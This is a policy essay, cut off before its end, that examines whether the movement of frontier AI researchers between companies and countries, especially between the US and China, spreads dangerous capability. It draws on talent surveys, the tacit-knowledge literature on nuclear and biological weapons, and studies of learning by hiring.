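# Managing the migration of frontier AI expertise as a proliferation and safety problem

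## Why would the movement of AI researchers be a proliferation problem?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, do that work, and their researchers change jobs and countries. These moves may cause a country to fall behind a rival. They may also spread a dangerous capability to more states, companies or groups, which is called *proliferation*, a term from nuclear policy. Debate about AI talent often fails to distinguish these two concerns.

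Yao Shunyu, for example, joined OpenAI as a researcher in June 2024 after finishing a doctorate at Princeton. He left in September 2025, according to The Standard's *Former OpenAI technical researcher Tian Yonglong joins Tencents LLM team*. On 17 December Tencent, the Chinese owner of WeChat, announced that he would be its chief AI scientist and run its AI infrastructure and large language model departments, according to Caixin's *Tencent Bets Its AI Future on 28-Year-Old From OpenAI* (2026).

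Yao clearly took skill with him to Tencent. *姚顺雨之后，又一名前OpenAI研究员加入腾讯* (Zheng, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes the changes he made there. He threw out a large amount of training data that did not help the model, had the model team and the team behind Tencent's consumer chatbot design their products together, and shifted the modellers' attention from public rankings to users' experience. In April 2026 Tencent released the first result, a model called Hy3 preview, for anyone to download. The praise in the article comes from Tencent's side, and nobody knows how the team would have done without him, but these decisions are still evidence that he brought skill with him.

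A researcher's contacts can move too. Yonglong Tian, a former OpenAI colleague of Yao's, followed Yao to Tencent in July 2026, according to TechNode (2026). Tian now reports to Yao and heads Tencent's work on models that handle images as well as text.

Secrets are harder to judge from outside, but nothing Zheng describes requires a stolen document. Recognising that much of a dataset is useless is a matter of judgement, and researchers keep that judgement when they leave. Writers on technology call this *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people learn by doing and pass on by working together, and that documents do not fully convey. *Explicit knowledge*, such as a formula, a recipe or code, can be written down. Confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law may limit the disclosure of specific information, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out, but they do not stop tacit expertise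 from spreading when researchers change jobs.

Researchers who move may also bring *safety culture*, the shared habits and expectations that decide how an organisation treats risk when safety takes time or money. A researcher who has watched colleagues delay a release over a bad test result might or might not expect the same of a new employer. In describing Yao's first months, Zheng discusses data and products but not safety practice.

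### What building a frontier model takes

A language model is a file of numbers called weights. Hy3 preview has 295 billion. Developers produce the weights by running a training program over a very large body of text on thousands of specialised chips, adjusting the numbers until the model predicts the text well. They then train it further on example tasks and feedback. A developer therefore needs chips (or "compute"), data, and training methods (or "algorithms"). *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper on how governments might police a halt to such research, lists these as the three drivers of progress. Developers also need people to find the algorithms, choose the data and keep the chips in use.

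*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) reports that the leading AI companies spend far more on compute than on researchers or data. It also cites a correlation of over 95% between the compute that goes into a model and its scores on standard tests. Based on these figures, one might guard the chips and let researchers move freely.

The argument for still caring about people is that they learn from experiments that are expensive to repeat. Scher reports a finding by Barnett that about half of the algorithmic innovations in two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing power to develop than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. That is more than most consumers own, but a university department could afford it. Testing ideas at scale is more expensive. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and the way to find out which is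 to run the large ones. A researcher who has seen ideas fail at scale on a previous employer's chips can therefore save the next employer some of that expense. Scher puts the number of researchers who matter for frontier development at only thousands or tens of thousands.

This scarcity may not last. Companies are working to automate AI research, and Scher expects that once AI systems can do it well, compute alone will be enough. If so, policies to control or attract human experts will be useful only for a limited time, perhaps a short one.

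### How capability spreads

People are one route among several:

- Published papers let anyone use a method as soon as its inventors describe it.
- Open weights are finished models that a developer posts for download, and no one can call the file back afterwards.
- Theft happens when an insider or a hacker copies weights, code or designs that their owner meant to keep.
- Training on a rival's outputs, or "distillation", means putting a very large number of questions to a stronger model and teaching one's own model from the answers.
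- Chips, whether a company buys them lawfully or through smugglers, let it train and run models that were out of its reach.
- People take what they know how to do to the next employer.

The first two routes have supporters as well as critics. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists lower barriers to entry and a wider community of developers among the benefits of open weights. The same effects would worry a nonproliferation official. Scher estimates that if companies publish and leak less, outsiders will have to work from what the open-source community knows, which is perhaps several months behind the frontier.

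The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, illustrates the legal difference between taking documents and leaving with know-how. Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages on Google's AI chips and data-centre software to a personal account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He did so while in talks to become chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and later told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026, but Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August the judge threw out the seven counts of economic espionage for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that the conduct would benefit China's government. The seven counts of trade-secret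 theft stand, and Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. All fourteen counts concerned the documents, so prosecutors would have had no such case if Ding had resigned and left with only an engineer's experience.

AI capabilities can also spread through distillation, without any researcher moving. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*, three US security agencies in September 2026 accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of extracting capabilities from American models through millions of queries, and called the practice the core of the companies' development strategy. China rejected the accusation (Associated Press, 2026). Distillation is also an ordinary technique, and the White House's technology adviser has defended its "legitimate"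 form, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

Opinions differ widely on how much of the spread is due to people. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls, compares AI to the encryption software that the United States tried and failed to contain in the 1990s. It holds that controls on the technology can become largely ineffective over time as experts move to the countries with the best rewards and computing infrastructure. DeepSeek is evidence for the other side. *The First Compute Arms Race* (2025) describes it as a frontier laboratory with an entirely domestic staff, many of whom never studied or did research abroad. One laboratory does not settle the question, but it shows that a country can reach the frontier without recruiting researchers back from California. DeepSeek's staff could also learn from published papers and, if the American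 agencies are right, from querying American models.

### One hire, two tests

Older discussions of scientists' migration mostly describe it in terms of gain and loss. *Brain drain* is a net loss of skilled people from a country or an institution. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) uses the term for poorer countries whose researchers leave for the main technology hubs, weakening what remains. Universities complain of it too, with some reason. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years, according to Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (2026). *Brain circulation* is movement in both directions, with migrants and returnees carrying knowledge and contacts between places. Tencent has both gained and lost researchers this way. Its head of pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) has left for the American start-up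 Thinking Machines Lab, according to Leiphone's *前腾讯混元预训练负责人姚星丞，加入Thinking Machines Lab*.

Brain drain and brain gain describe a particular country's or company's loss or gain of talent, while proliferation concerns the total number of developers with a dangerous capability. This distinction separates two policies that sound alike. *Racing* aims to put one's own country or company ahead, regardless of the effect on the number of capable developers or the pace of development. *Nonproliferation* aims to slow or limit the spread of a dangerous capability, regardless of who would gain from it. One can assess any hire against each aim.

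One way to judge a researcher's move is to ask whether one's own side gains. The answer depends on who is asking, since Yao's move to Tencent was a loss for Washington and a gain for Beijing. DiEuliis and Giordano (2025), in *Brain Scanning*, an essay for the US National Defense University, apply this test when they call the loss of American-trained scientists to China "a significant force multiplier" for Chinese strategic advantage. Companies race as well as governments. Yao told an industry audience in June 2026 that "the second half of the race" was just starting, referring to markets and products, Deng (2026) reported in *Tencent's AI chief dismisses lag concerns, says race a 'long-term game'*. Some analysts doubt that gains should be measured by individual hires. Simon (2026), in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, treats the contest as one between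 whole research systems, in which America's edge has been its openness.

Washington and Beijing should agree that Yao's move from OpenAI to Tencent did not reduce the number of actors able to build something dangerous. OpenAI could build frontier models before Yao left and still can. Unlike uranium taken from a storeroom, know-how stays with the colleagues who remain, so a departure tends to copy a capability rather than remove it. At best for nonproliferation, the number of capable developers stayed the same, and at worst Tencent joined them. Which of these happened depends on what Tencent would have done without Yao. It already had money, a model team and domestic competitors to learn from, so the hire most likely helped it become a capable developer somewhat sooner.

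If the hire went the other way, and an American start-up recruited Yao from Tencent, Washington's side would gain, so the move would pass the first test. But Tencent would still have its team and its methods, and the start-up might be able to build something it could not build before. The number of capable developers would stay the same or rise by one. A government could therefore win every such contest for talent without doing anything for nonproliferation.

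Conversely, several governments might pay an expert in a third country to stay in harmless civilian work so that no armed group can hire that person. This would prevent a dangerous project without putting anyone ahead. The two aims can also coincide, as when a company hires someone who would otherwise have worked for a pariah state.

Specialists disagree about what counts as "dangerous". Hendrycks and colleagues use "nonproliferation" only for keeping weapons-grade AI from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. They discuss the immigration of AI scientists in a different chapter, on competitiveness. By their standard, Yao's move is not a proliferation event, but it would be one if Tencent later posted a model that can help someone make a pathogen. Scher fears that someone will build superintelligence before it is safe to do so. By that standard, every additional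 capable laboratory adds to the danger, including an American one. Whether the movement of researchers looks like a proliferation problem depends largely on which of these dangers seems more real.

Protecting the US lead in AI and preventing wider proliferation are, in practice, separate aims. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists open-sourcing as a risk to the US lead and, separately, as a broader proliferation risk. *How powerful AI gets cheap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the United States and China might agree to stop advanced AI from spreading to others while both continue to pursue it, much as the nuclear powers did with nuclear weapons.

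The proliferation framing appeals to people largely because of what happened when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Western governments feared that unpaid Soviet weapons scientists would sell their skills abroad, so they paid them to do civilian research. Critics reply that most AI work is already civilian, and NIPP (2026), an American defence-policy institute, calls it a category error to treat a general-purpose capability as a class of weapons. Critics also object that suspicion of experts soon becomes suspicion of a nationality. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) describes American strength in AI as "built on Chinese talent". Hendrycks and colleagues, who are themselves worried about China, estimate that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of the researchers at most US AI companies, and warn that removing them en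 masse would drive that talent abroad.

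## Where do frontier AI researchers train, work and move?

Yao Shunyu earned a first degree in China, studied and worked in the United States, and then returned to China. Most Chinese AI researchers follow a different path. Many stay in the United States, many never leave China, and some change employers several times without crossing a border. Governments would need different tools to influence each of these choices. Visa and residence rules may affect whether a researcher already in the United States returns to China. They come too late for someone who decided years ago not to leave China. Washington could only have influenced that choice by making moving more attractive. Moves between companies within a country depend mostly on pay and contracts.

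### Counting conference authors

Nobody keeps a register of frontier AI researchers, so most estimates start with people who write conference papers. One large count, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (Carnegie Endowment, September 2026), uses the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, which accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors. It traces more than 10,000 of those authors from first degree to current employer. Ifeng's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026) gives the exact number as 10,280. The career histories came from OpenReview, the website where researchers submit papers to the conference and describe their own careers. AI tools helped process the records and people checked the results, according to Stan's *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (2026).

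Ma and Yang call these authors the "Navy Seals" of the field. That seems generous for a conference that accepts about a quarter of the papers it receives, by KrASIA's figures. But the sample is large, and earlier editions of the study used the same basic method, which allows a comparison over time:

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All authors: share working in China | 27% | 41% |
| All authors: share working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
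| All authors: share with a first degree from China | 46% | 57% |
| Authors with a first degree from China: share working in China | 57% | 69% |

The exact size of the change is uncertain. The 2022 edition had a much smaller sample, and Sheehan and Zhuang, who also work at Carnegie, give that year's shares as 28% for China and 42% for the United States. The Economist separately sampled 600 random papers from the 2025 conference, with almost 4,000 authors, and found 37% of them in China and 32% in the United States. All of these counts show that China has overtaken the United States.

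Multiplying the last two rows of the table gives the share of all the authors who took a first degree in China and also work there. This share rose from about 26% in 2022 to about 39% in 2025, which accounts for nearly all of China's gain. Roughly half of the rise comes from the larger number of Chinese graduates among the authors, and half from the larger share of those graduates who work in China.

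Researchers from other countries make up only one or two of China's 41 points, although Beijing has created a visa for scientists and offered generous grants over the past two years, as The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports. American institutions depend far more on foreigners. Only 13% of the authors took a first degree in the United States. Of those, 89% still work there, and they make up about a third of the American total. The Economist found that authors with Chinese first degrees make up another third.

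Ma and Yang define a country's retention rate as the share of its graduates who work there. South Korea's rate is 77%, between those of the United States and China, and Europe's is 60%. Researchers who went abroad and came back count as retained, so a high rate does not mean that nobody left.

The study also reports a ratio of 30 to 1. According to Ma and Yang's own page, for each author with an American first degree who works in China, about 30 authors with Chinese first degrees work in the United States, down from 46 in 2022. The ratio cannot measure returns to China, because when someone like Yao goes home, the larger group shrinks by one and the smaller group stays the same. Press reports explain the ratio in different ways. The Straits Times describes it in terms of researchers making opposite journeys, which could easily be mistaken for a comparison of departures and returns.

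A similar caution applies to Ma and Yang's report that the United States gained 2,145 researchers on balance in 2025 while China lost 1,729. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives the American share of the authors as 34.2%, or about 3,500 of 10,280. About 1,300 of the authors took their first degrees in the United States. The difference, about 2,200, is close to the reported gain. The "gain" therefore seems to count moves made over whole careers, some of them decades ago, rather than one year's arrivals.

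The number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, according to Fortune's (2026) account of Stanford's 2026 report on the state of AI. More still arrive than leave. Because researchers already in the country can stay for years, the American total could remain large for some time even as arrivals, its main source, decline.

### Where DeepSeek found its staff

DeepSeek's staff are easier to study than those of most developers because the company credits them by name in its papers. The Hoover Institution's *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (2026), by Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart, written with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, examines the seven papers that describe the company's main models, which have 356 authors in total. Johnston and Zegart could establish affiliations for 271 of them, and 145 of those (53.5%) had only ever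 worked or studied at Chinese institutions. A year earlier, when there were five papers to examine, the figure was 55.2%.

Foreign experience seems to be more common at the centre of the company. Of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers, only ten had purely Chinese careers. The Economist, though, reports that no core contributor to R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous, held a foreign degree. Both can be true, because an internship or a visit abroad may give someone a foreign affiliation without a degree. Most of the American stays recorded in the first edition of the study were short. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, found that 31 of the 49 authors with an American affiliation had spent just one year in the country.

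Zegart and Johnston took these figures from OpenAlex, a catalogue that links research papers to their authors and the authors' institutions. The American affiliations they list as current for DeepSeek authors include Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka. People who build language models in China are unlikely to work at either, and the most likely explanation is that the catalogue has merged some researchers with others of the same name. Such mergers add foreign affiliations to careers that had none, so the true share of purely Chinese careers may be higher than 53.5%. It could also be lower, because the catalogue would miss a student's year abroad if the student published nothing there.

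Even with these doubts, tighter American rules on researchers' departures seem unlikely to have deprived DeepSeek of most of its staff. Johnston and Zegart distinguish the problem of retention (researchers who train in America and leave) from the problem of independence (researchers who never needed America).

### One hundred people in America

On retention, Johnston and Zegart rely on the finding that 70.3% of the DeepSeek authors whose careers crossed a border are now in China. Most of those who had spent five or more years in the United States also returned to China. On their own, these figures look like evidence that the United States trains Chinese researchers and then loses them.

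Sheehan and Zhuang found almost the reverse. Their sample of 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019 included 100 people who had taken first degrees in China and were then working or studying at American institutions. When they checked in 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were elsewhere. Of those still at American institutions, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were doctoral students or junior researchers.

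The two findings describe different groups, so they do not conflict. Suppose that 1,000 Chinese researchers work in America and 100 of them go home, 30 of them to the same company. Tracking all 1,000 would show that 90% stayed. But everyone on the company's staff list who had worked in America would be a returnee, because the 900 who stayed work for someone else. DeepSeek's author lists are therefore good evidence of where a Chinese developer finds its staff, but not of how well America retains researchers.

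Sheehan and Zhuang's sample has only 100 people, so with sampling error alone the true rate could be anywhere from about 80% to a little over 90%. Six years may also be too short to see who eventually returns. *China AI Atlas*, an early-stage website that groups researchers by the year of their doctorate, shows that many in the older groups who studied abroad have returned, while many in the younger groups have yet to decide.

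The Economist does find more returns to China. Among NeurIPS authors with Chinese first degrees and foreign graduate degrees, the share who had gone back rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025. Some of that rise could come from the sampling. The Economist took a fresh sample each time, so a Chinese graduate who joined a secretive American company and stopped publishing would be missing from the 2025 figures, while one who became a professor in Beijing could still appear in them.

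Sheehan and Zhuang report that in 2019, 37% of authors with Chinese first degrees were at Chinese institutions and 56% were at American ones. By 2025, 69% worked in China. If nearly nine in ten of those already in America stayed there, returns can explain only a small part of this shift. Most of it must come from younger researchers who never left China, or never moved abroad for long. Ma and Yang suggest two reasons, more jobs in China's AI industry and tighter American visa rules. An American policy that concentrated on keeping researchers already there would address the part of the problem that has changed least.

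Counting heads can also hide the importance of individuals. The ten who went back include two company founders, two leaders at large technology companies and five professors. One founder, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and started Moonshot AI in Beijing. Sheehan and Zhuang date his return to 2023, while The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026) describes him returning straight after his doctorate in 2019. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that ranks alongside those of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the same article. An 87% retention rate is good for a country that wants a large research workforce, but it is less reassuring for anyone worried about the number of frontier developers, because one person among the other 13% helped create another frontier developer.

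### People who do not publish

All of these studies depend on publications, and frontier companies publish less than universities. The Economist gives two reasons why a conference count may overstate China's strength. Chinese academics need conference papers for promotion, and Chinese companies that release their models openly may also be more willing to publish, whereas leading American researchers increasingly work in laboratories that keep their methods secret. Google topped Ma and Yang's ranking of institutions in 2022, and Peking University topped it in 2025. Google may have lost researchers to rivals or let them publish less, and the ranking can't distinguish between the two.

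Two staff lists offer partial evidence about the closed laboratories. The Economist checked 483 people whom OpenAI credited for its GPT-5 model and found that 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. That list included marketing, design and management staff, so the share among researchers could well be higher. A leaked list of the first researchers at Meta's "superintelligence" laboratory described half of them as coming from China. Neither list is close to a census, but both include many people who studied in or came from China, so Chinese talent policy affects the American laboratories too.

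Conference papers also cover far more people than building frontier models requires. A recruiter in 36Kr's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* estimated that about 200 people in China can lead large-scale pre-training. Ma and Yang's sample contains some 4,200 authors working in China. Even if the true number is several times the recruiter's estimate, most of those authors have never led such a project, and some of the people who have may not be in the sample. A large move of frontier expertise could therefore barely show up in the conference figures, and a large change in those figures may not reflect any change at the frontier.

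First degrees are a rough guide to origin. A Chinese citizen who took a first degree at an American university counts as American, and so is not among Sheehan and Zhuang's 100 researchers.

### From American laboratories to Chinese companies

The best evidence about senior researchers is often news about named individuals. Yonglong Tian, who followed Yao from OpenAI to Tencent in July 2026, studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing, then in Hong Kong, and then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI前研究员田永龙加入腾讯，将参与VLM相关研发*. Tian joined Google Research in late 2022, moved to Google DeepMind in May 2024, and later went to OpenAI, according to Leiphone's *独家｜姚顺雨前同事田永龙加盟腾讯*. Tencent also merged its language-model and multimodal teams into one department under Yao in July 2026, according to TechNode.

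Tencent lost people during the same period. Pang Tianyu, a chief research scientist, resigned in November after less than nine months, and Bo Liefeng, who had run the old multimodal department, was also leaving, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). Yao Xingcheng, the head of pre-training, had left in July for Thinking Machines Lab in America. The start-up offered clearly more than Tencent's pay, already tens of millions of yuan a year (10 million yuan is about $1.4 million), according to Yang (2026), in *消息称前腾讯混元预训练负责人姚星丞，加入OpenAI前CTO所创AI公司*. Yao Xingcheng came through the same elite computing programme at Tsinghua as Yao Shunyu, who moved from America to Tencent within eight months of Yao Xingcheng's departure.

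These cases show that Chinese companies can now attract people from the best American laboratories. They don't show how often this happens, because there are few of them and newspapers are more likely to report a famous researcher's return than a decision to stay. Nobody has published a full count of such moves.

### Changing employer within a country

Far more people move between companies inside China. Tech Planet's *字节腾讯阿里AI人才大迁徙* (2026) counted more than a hundred moves by senior AI staff at the large technology companies and leading model start-ups in the past year. In that time, nearly 70 technical staff left Seed, the unit of TikTok's owner ByteDance that builds its main models. Almost 30 of them, about as many people as DeepSeek has in its entire core team, joined another large Chinese company, which ChinaTechNews names as Tencent. They included Feng Jiashi, who had led Seed's basic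 research on vision.

A recruiter warned Tech Planet against reading these departures as a crisis at ByteDance, which loses many people partly because it employs so many. *AI人才3次大迁徙* (Xu, 2026) describes earlier waves in which rivals first hired from the model team at Baidu, the search company, then from China's model start-ups, and then from Alibaba and others. The recruiter said DeepSeek and Moonshot have kept their people far better.

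These moves affect proliferation differently. An engineer who goes from ByteDance to Tencent strengthens one existing developer at some expense to another. An engineer who leaves to start a company might create a new developer, but most founders who left ByteDance have built applications instead of entering the crowded market for general-purpose models. Wu Tian, a vice president of Baidu, left to run AI research at Sany, which makes heavy machinery. Only about a dozen Chinese companies can still afford to sustain large-scale pre-training, the same recruiter estimates, and fewer teams are trying. The number of frontier developers can therefore fall even while many people move between companies.

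The best systematic data on such moves cover other countries. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses about 535 million employment records to follow AI workers between companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. The tenth of companies that hired the most took 73% of these workers in 2022, up from 56% in 2010. Yet in the United States, only about 73% of the companies at the centre of the market kept that position from one year to the next, compared with about 91% in the market for other workers.

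These numbers are only a rough guide to frontier AI. The records stop in the year ChatGPT was released, and the keywords Li and colleagues used to identify AI jobs were broad enough to put Walmart and JPMorgan Chase among the ten most central American companies. Still, if hiring at the frontier is similar, a company could lose even a large lead in talent.

### Pay

Chinese pay has risen quickly, even for interns. 36Kr gives the following ranges for China's model developers in 2026, based on interviews with recruiters and staff:

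| Group | Pay | In US dollars, roughly | How many |
|---|---|---|---|
| The biggest stars | Above 100 million yuan a year | Above $14 million | A few in each company's model team |
| Well-known senior staff | Above 10 million yuan a year | Above $1.4 million | 10 to 20 in each large company |
| The most sought-after new graduates | 5 million yuan a year or more | $700,000 or more | Dozens in each company |
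| Ordinary model researchers | 2 to 3 million yuan a year | $280,000 to $420,000 | The largest group |
| Doctoral interns in core areas | 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day | $700 to $830 | Not given |

Recruiters benefit from making the market seem competitive, and some of these packages include shares or options that may lose value. Still, pay is clearly rising. An employee at one large company said an ordinary researcher would now expect at least 2 million yuan, double the figure a year earlier. Even so, Meta's reported $250 million offer, averaged per year, is more than four times the threshold for the top Chinese group.

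Government money looks small by comparison. The Qiming Plan, one of Beijing's programmes for bringing researchers home, offers salaries of more than 700,000 yuan, plus research grants and help with housing, according to The Economist. An ordinary researcher at a Chinese model company earns about three or four times that. The programme may well matter to a professor choosing between universities, but it is very unlikely to have drawn Yao or Tian to Tencent. The early-career returnees The Economist interviewed mentioned the job market, interesting work and being near their families.

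Pay does not fully explain where researchers work within China either. According to ChinaTechNews, recruiters told Tech Planet that offers below 20 million yuan no longer tempt senior DeepSeek researchers who are considering leaving. Core staff have rarely left the company despite offers on that scale.

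## How much capability travels in a researcher's head?

Tencent released Hy3 preview about four months after it announced Yao Shunyu's appointment. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of that model came from things Yao had learned at OpenAI. The general question is much older than AI. Governments have long worried about weapons scientists moving to the wrong country, and a few sociologists and political scientists have studied in some detail what such a person could contribute. They mostly conclude that an expert who arrives alone contributes less than one would fear, but that one who joins a good team can contribute more.

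### What bomb designers know

MacKenzie and Spinardi made the best-known version of the argument in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They held that bomb design depends so much on tacit knowledge that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented", and anyone who wanted them back would have to repeat something like the original invention.

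Their evidence starts at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. In April 1943 the physicist Robert Serber gave the first recruits five lectures that already contained the idea of the bomb, and the remaining work looked easy. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, which includes a later version of the study, Robert Oppenheimer had guessed that about six people could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory was for six theorists, twelve experimentalists, their assistants and five secretaries, but less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Much of the extra work was engineering. Nobody knew how to mould plutonium, cast high explosive without cracks or bubbles, or set off a whole shell of it at virtually the same moment.

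Designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed said that computers had not removed the need for this kind of skill. A newcomer with a background in the right physics took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. In the late 1980s the United States had about fifty good designers. One of them had tried to write down what he knew in a classified textbook, and couldn't. The designers had a motive to overstate the importance of their judgement, since many of them were fighting a ban on nuclear tests, and the need for skill that comes from testing is an argument against a ban. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, but reply that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge.

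The Soviet and British attempts to copy the American plutonium bomb come close to an experiment. The Soviet team had a detailed diagram and description from Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, but nobody who had worked on the American project. Copying the bomb took them four years, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project itself. Their leader, Yuli Khariton, listed 70 people he wanted for the design centre and had to explain why he needed so many, but he turned out to need many times that number. Britain, by contrast, had sent a mission of more than twenty people to Los Alamos, including Fuchs. They helped to write a manual from memory in the hope of avoiding "all the laborious Los Alamos work", but the British copy took five years.

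These dates almost certainly don't mean that people were worth less than papers. Stalin gave the Soviet project enormous priority, while parts of the British state were slow to release skilled staff. Both countries also had to produce their own plutonium, so nobody can say how long the design alone would have taken. The gaps in the British veterans' knowledge are more informative than the dates. The veterans could list the bomb's components very clearly, but none of them knew how to make a crucible that would hold molten plutonium without dissolving or reacting with it. The Americans had done most of their research on such crucibles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, not at Los Alamos. A big project divides its know-how among thousands of staff at several sites, so a group of twenty can leave with large gaps in their knowledge.

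Some of the historical record suggests that countries can develop nuclear weapons without much help from experienced designers. The first tests of the later nuclear states all seem to have worked, although most of their designers had no extensive contact with an earlier team. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs made that step faster than it had. *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, published in Nautilus, describes an American test of whether novices could produce a credible design. The Livermore weapons laboratory picked three young physicists for their ignorance of nuclear weapons and gave them only unclassified information. They succeeded, but they did not have to build the bomb, which was the stage that had delayed the Soviet and British teams.

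Dennis argues in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, that a weapons programme without tacit knowledge fails more often at first, costs more and takes longer, but can still succeed. Dennis calls the missing knowledge a "show slower" and considers the delay useful because it gives diplomacy and sanctions time to work. Assessments of a recruit should therefore estimate how much time they would save.

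### Germ weapons and the need for a team

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, made a similar argument about biological weapons after interviewing former American and Soviet weapons scientists. In Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she counts only the American and Soviet programmes as successful, and only to a limited extent, even though microbes, equipment and papers are far easier to get than plutonium for a nuclear bomb.

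Her best case for judging the value of recruits is Vector, a Soviet institute founded in the 1970s. Its staff were first-rate virologists from civilian science, and its director was a famous smallpox expert. Experienced weapons scientists from another Soviet institute trained the staff, who still took about five years to learn the work. The Americans had started with no such trainers, and some told her they took about two decades to feel they understood their microbes well enough. The comparison suggests that good teachers save a great deal of time, but the figures rest partly on scientists' memories, and the two programmes differed in many other ways.

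Moving even an experienced team can cause trouble. In Eden, Egert and colleagues' (2016) *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, a set of book reviews by scholars, Egert recalls the long delays and repeated failures when the American and Soviet bioweapons programmes moved work between sites. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo lost know-how in the same way when it moved its germ work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's (2012) *Barriers to bioweapons* argues that secret programmes suffer most, because people who can't talk freely can't learn much from each other.

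This argument can be taken too far, since the Soviet programme, for all its inefficiency, made hundreds of tons of anthrax, as Eden notes in the roundtable. In *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, Vogel studied a former production plant in Kazakhstan. She agrees that money, recipes and equipment are not enough, but argues that this makes the former staff important, because the missing skills lie in their experience.

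Both bodies of work imply that an expert's knowledge becomes a capability only if the expert has colleagues who know the other parts of the job, equipment to work with, and time to adapt old habits to a new place. Consistent with this, Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, found that states that succeeded in building nuclear weapons almost never recruited foreigners for any significant part of the work. Instead, they sent their own scientists to train in foreign laboratories and then brought them home to a programme that was ready to use them. Iran seems to be a partial exception. According to Dennis, it imported a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach the manufacture of electronics for fast detonators, but he brought one specific skill to an existing programme.

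Tencent fully met the condition. It had a model team, chips and money before Yao came, and he could work openly. AI know-how is also easier to rebuild than a bomb designer's. Nuclear tests were rare and expensive, and the explosion destroyed the instruments closest to it, while a model developer can run many small experiments a week and record every number. Code and weights can also be copied exactly, whereas two bombs built from the same drawings may differ in ways that matter. For these reasons, the five or ten years given in the weapons studies is probably far too long for AI. A terrorist group would be closer to the older cases, because it would have to recruit secretly and keep its members apart.

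### What companies learn when they hire

Economists and management scholars call the commercial version of this "learning by hiring" and usually trace it through patents, which cite the earlier inventions they build on. Almeida and Kogut (1999), in *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks*, followed the careers of people who held important semiconductor patents. They found that in some regions, above all Silicon Valley, later patents drew heavily on local inventions, and that engineers' moves between firms helped explain why.

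In *Learning-by-Hiring*, Song, Almeida and Wu (2003) studied engineers who had moved from American firms to foreign ones to find out when a hire passes on knowledge. The new employer learned more when it was less committed to its existing technical approaches, when the engineer's expertise was very different from its own, and when the engineer worked outside its core business. Moves across borders transferred knowledge about as well as moves within a country.

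If the same holds for frontier AI, an experienced researcher may add little to a company that already has hundreds, but could matter a great deal to one that has none, provided it has the chips and staff to follow up. That would be a problem for nonproliferation. However, patent citations show only that a firm used an idea, not whether it could have done so without the hire.

Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, tested whether companies that hired from firms with a larger share of AI workers sold more than one would expect from their materials, capital and labour. They identified some 1.2 million AI workers by keywords in the job titles and descriptions of about 460 million American job records from 2010 to 2023. Their sample contains 3,502 public companies, of which 2,189 had hired AI workers from other firms.

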